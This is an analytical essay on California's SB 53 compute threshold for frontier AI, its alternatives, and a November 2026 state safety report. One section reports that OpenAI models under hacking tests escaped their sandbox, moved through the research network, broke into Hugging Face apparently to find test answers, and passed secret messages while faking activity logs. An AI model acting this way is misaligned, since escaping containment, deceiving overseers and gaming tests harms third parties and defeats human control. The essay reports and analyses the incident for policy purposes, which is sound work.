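McCandlish made his statement on 4 December 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude, and that some of the year's models had taken considerably less than 10^26 operations. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research. Companies usually keep these totals secret from competitors, but McCandlish said the matter had become too important for secrecy.

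He named no models and did not explain how Anthropic counts. Kaplan gave the same figure that day, but he also works for Anthropic, so his statement isn't independent confirmation. The answer could depend on the counting method. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and, by the 6ND rule, another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 6 × 10^25. If the model generated four tokens for every one it learned from, and the developer also counts the operations used to generate them, reinforcement learning comes to 7 × 10^25 and the total to 10^26. A model distilled from a larger one could also have a low total that reflects little of the computation behind it.

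Anthropic made a similar statement in 2025, according to a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. The company told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. If McCandlish is right, most of them still had not reached 10^26 FLOP a year later.

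Anthropic could easily have afforded larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and a run of 10^26 operations at $2 per chip-hour would cost about 1.4% of that. The claim is therefore surprising, but it is not implausible, because experiments and users take up most of a developer's chips. At that level of spending, Anthropic could cross the threshold with its next model if it chose to.

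The claim would also affect forecasts of how many models regulators must oversee. Kumar and Manning expect 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026, assuming that the largest runs take a substantial share of all training compute. If a leading developer puts much less compute into each run, their figure may be too high and would also leave out some of the best models.

California's SB 53 would still regulate Anthropic in part. "Most" implies that at least one of its models may have been above the threshold, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Anthropic would then need to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and have protections for whistleblowers. But the transparency reports and the duty to report incidents apply only to frontier models, so they would not cover the company's models below 10^26, however capable.

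### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped from an isolated environment. They found an unknown flaw in the internal service that fetched software from outside, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers to their test.

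OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. At a hearing in August, an official from the governor's emergency office said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He meant the law's threshold for how serious an incident must be, which is unrelated to compute. KQED explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

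National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists one more kind of reportable incident that might have applied, a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deception. According to Mission Local, however, the reporting duty covers such behaviour only outside an evaluation. That exclusion makes sense when researchers invite a model to deceive them in a test, but much less sense when the model leaves the test and attacks another company.

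McCandlish instead argues that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left the incident outside regulation. The public record supports the officials' explanation better, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but both explanations could be right. If the models were above 10^26, a lower threshold would have changed nothing, since the incident would still not have been serious enough to report. A broader definition of an incident would not have been enough on its own if the models were below the threshold.

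Legislators don't know how much SB 53 covers in practice. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 partly because he thought a focus on the most expensive and largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". The same objection applies to the compute threshold in SB 53, which he signed a year later.

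California also has laws that apply regardless of how much compute was used to train a model. In November, its attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But the suit came four months after the attack.

### What California's November 2026 report would change

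California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A change to the 10^26 compute threshold is not among the main recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), or in the longer list in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

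The recommendations would close the other gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, and that the deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to two. State-licensed independent evaluators would oversee the companies continuously, and the state could order a company to shut down a model that posed an imminent danger.

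The proposals leave open which developers and models a new law would cover. The governor's summary refers to standards for "all AI companies", while Wiblin describes them as applying to every large frontier company. If legislators kept SB 53's definition of a frontier model, a company could lose control of a very capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations without having to report it. The state's Department of Technology must give its first advice on the definitions by 1 January 2027, and could raise this before legislators settle on a text.

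The report does propose a new use of compute as a measure. Companies would tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that AI systems use to do AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. This would track the whole company's activity, so it would work even if all its models came from modest training runs. Wiblin notes that the law would need a definition of AI research that companies cannot evade by relabelling their work.

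None of this is binding. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue incident reporting and shutdown powers. He did not mention the cap on AI research when he welcomed the report. A law that California passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, unless two thirds of both houses vote to bring it in immediately or the governor calls a special session. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about sevenfold between December 2026 and January 2028.

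### Ways to repair or replace the threshold

The table applies the present American threshold and five alternatives to three invented models. For the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, the assumed size of that run is 5 × 10^26 operations, about what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

| Rule | Leading model from a rich company, 6 × 10^25 | Equally good model from a small start-up, 5 × 10^24 | Outdated model from a rich company, 2 × 10^25 |
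|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 | No | No | No |
| More than 10^25, large developers only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Company revenue or research spending | Yes | No | Yes |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | Yes | No | No |
| Designation by an authority | If officials notice it | If officials notice it | No |
| Capability trigger | Yes, once tested | Yes, if anyone tests it | No |

#### A lower threshold for large developers

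When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for the models of large AI developers. A company could still work out before training whether the law will apply, which is what makes compute attractive to legislators. The lower threshold would also match the European figure, and limiting it to large developers would spare start-ups. If Anthropic's leading models took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train, the lower threshold would cover them immediately.

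A lower threshold also covers models well behind the frontier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10^25, about three times as many as above 10^26, though the size test would exclude some of them. The lower threshold would also become outdated, as the old one did. At 3x a year, dividing the threshold by ten offsets 2.1 years of progress.

Someone therefore has to keep revising the definition. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises California's method, in which an agency only recommends changes each year and the legislature must enact them. California passes hundreds of substantial bills a year and may well act on the advice. The method is riskier in Congress, which has passed no comprehensive AI law.

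Anthropic helped write the rule, which raises the suspicion that it would benefit. It already has to deal with the European threshold and publishes long safety reports, so a matching American rule would cost it less than it would cost a large competitor that sells only in the United States. The proposed duties may not cost it much either. Zvi, in *AI #173*, a weekly review of AI news, calls them "not ambitious". But McCandlish argues that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and more of its models would fall under the law. He concedes that Anthropic cannot see its competitors' figures.

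If he is right about Anthropic's efficiency, the present threshold favours the company, because its best models escape duties that apply to less efficient competitors. The proposal would end that advantage, and because it exempts smaller developers, it would do little to keep newcomers out. The suspicion is a good reason to check Anthropic's numbers but a weak argument against 10^25.

#### Revenue and research spending

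A regulator can identify a rich developer from its accounts, however efficiently the developer trains its models. Research spending is the better measure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose in 2025, while the final training run for its main model probably used less compute than before. A test based on research spending would have captured that growth, which a compute threshold for single models missed.

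The test doesn't identify which of a company's models need attention. Applied alone, it would impose the same duties on a company's small translation model as on its leading model, so legislators would still need a second test for models. It also misses a small company that catches up cheaply. The FRONTIER Act combines a compute threshold with tests of revenue and spending, but Zvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that its full licensing scheme starts only at very high levels of revenue and spending.

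#### Thresholds relative to the largest run

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would cover a fairly steady number of models each year, but it works badly if the most capable models are not the ones trained with the most compute. If one company trained a model with 2.5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26. The models that McCandlish says are below 10^26 would then fall well short of the threshold and leave the class because another company had trained a larger model.

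A regulator could instead lower the threshold each year by the estimated gain in efficiency. This would keep the threshold at roughly the same level of ability, but the number of covered models would grow quickly, and developers would argue about the rate. Published estimates range from 3x to 60x a year, so a threshold of 10^26 could fall to anywhere between 3.3 × 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^24 after the first year.

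#### Designation by an authority

The European Commission can designate individual models, so it can cover a cheap model with leading abilities that every rule based on size would miss. Caputo points out that this power works only if officials know where to look. They can do that while a few familiar companies lead the field, but it gets harder once many companies can produce such models in different ways. He expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives a definite answer.

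Discretion can also go wrong. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, citing a way around Fable's safeguards. Zvi, a sharp critic of the decision, says the method amounted to asking the model to fix faulty code, and that two other models easily found the same weaknesses. A designation power needs published criteria and a way to contest decisions, both of which the European procedure has, and enough expert staff to apply the criteria.

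Some opponents of regulation distrust any official who can change what a law covers. Zvi describes an early analysis of the FRONTIER Act that condemned the bill for letting the regulator move its thresholds, even though the regulator could only raise them, which would free developers from the rules. This distrust still makes a broad power to designate models harder to pass in the United States than in Europe.

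#### Capability triggers

A capability trigger is based on a model's dangerous abilities, so it stays effective as training gets cheaper. The federal order of June 2026 uses a capability trigger for hacking. Kaplan favours a combination of measures over any single threshold. He suggests general benchmarks after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI speeds up research. He would also put outside auditors inside the companies and delay a frontier model's internal deployment before the developer uses it to build successors.

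Capability tests can understate what a model can do, and a rule that depends on their results can take effect too late. In the Hugging Face incident, the attack happened while OpenAI was still measuring what its models could do, before a duty triggered by a failed test would have begun. Rules about secure testing have to apply before anyone knows the result, so regulators need something they can measure in advance, such as compute or research spending.

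These drawbacks favour combining several measures. A training threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers would identify most of the likely candidates early, a test of research spending would cover companies whose training totals are misleadingly low, and designation would let regulators add the occasional cheap model from another developer. Regulators would then use capability tests to decide how strict the safeguards should be. The EU already has most of these measures, while the American state laws lack designation and have a threshold that may be too high.

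### Whether a threshold only decides whom to examine

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that critics expect too much of them. Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold only identifies which models need a closer look, and that the safeguards depend on what that look finds. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) similarly describes SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

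The reply answers the complaint that many models above a threshold are harmless, but it is much weaker against the complaint that dangerous models fall below it, because nobody has to examine those. Missing dangerous models does the most harm when a law is designed to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 writers, describes the purpose of SB 53 as giving legislators evidence about risk before they commit to stricter rules. If the law leaves out the most efficient frontier models, the evidence will come from less efficient ones, and legislators may conclude that the risks are smaller than they are. The report counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

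SB 53 reduces the problem by regulating companies as well as models. A developer with one model trained using more than 10^26 operations has to publish a framework, and regulators know whom to ask about its other models. This doesn't help with a company that reaches the frontier without ever crossing the threshold.

The leading models may also exceed the threshold again. Transformer reported in 2025 that a chip shortage was one reason companies had stopped scaling up pretraining. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 operations would probably have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The largest site can now perform 10^26 operations in about two days. If developers use such sites for bigger runs, the threshold will cover their best models again. It would still not cover models from companies that reach the same abilities a year or two later with a tenth of the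 compute.

The defenders' reply therefore justifies compute as a first filter only if the threshold is below the compute used to train the least compute-intensive frontier model. It does not support 10^26 in particular. To set the right figure, a regulator would need confidential training compute totals for models above and below the current threshold. SB 53 does not require developers to report these totals, so the best public evidence about frontier models below 10^26 is one company's voluntary statement about itself.
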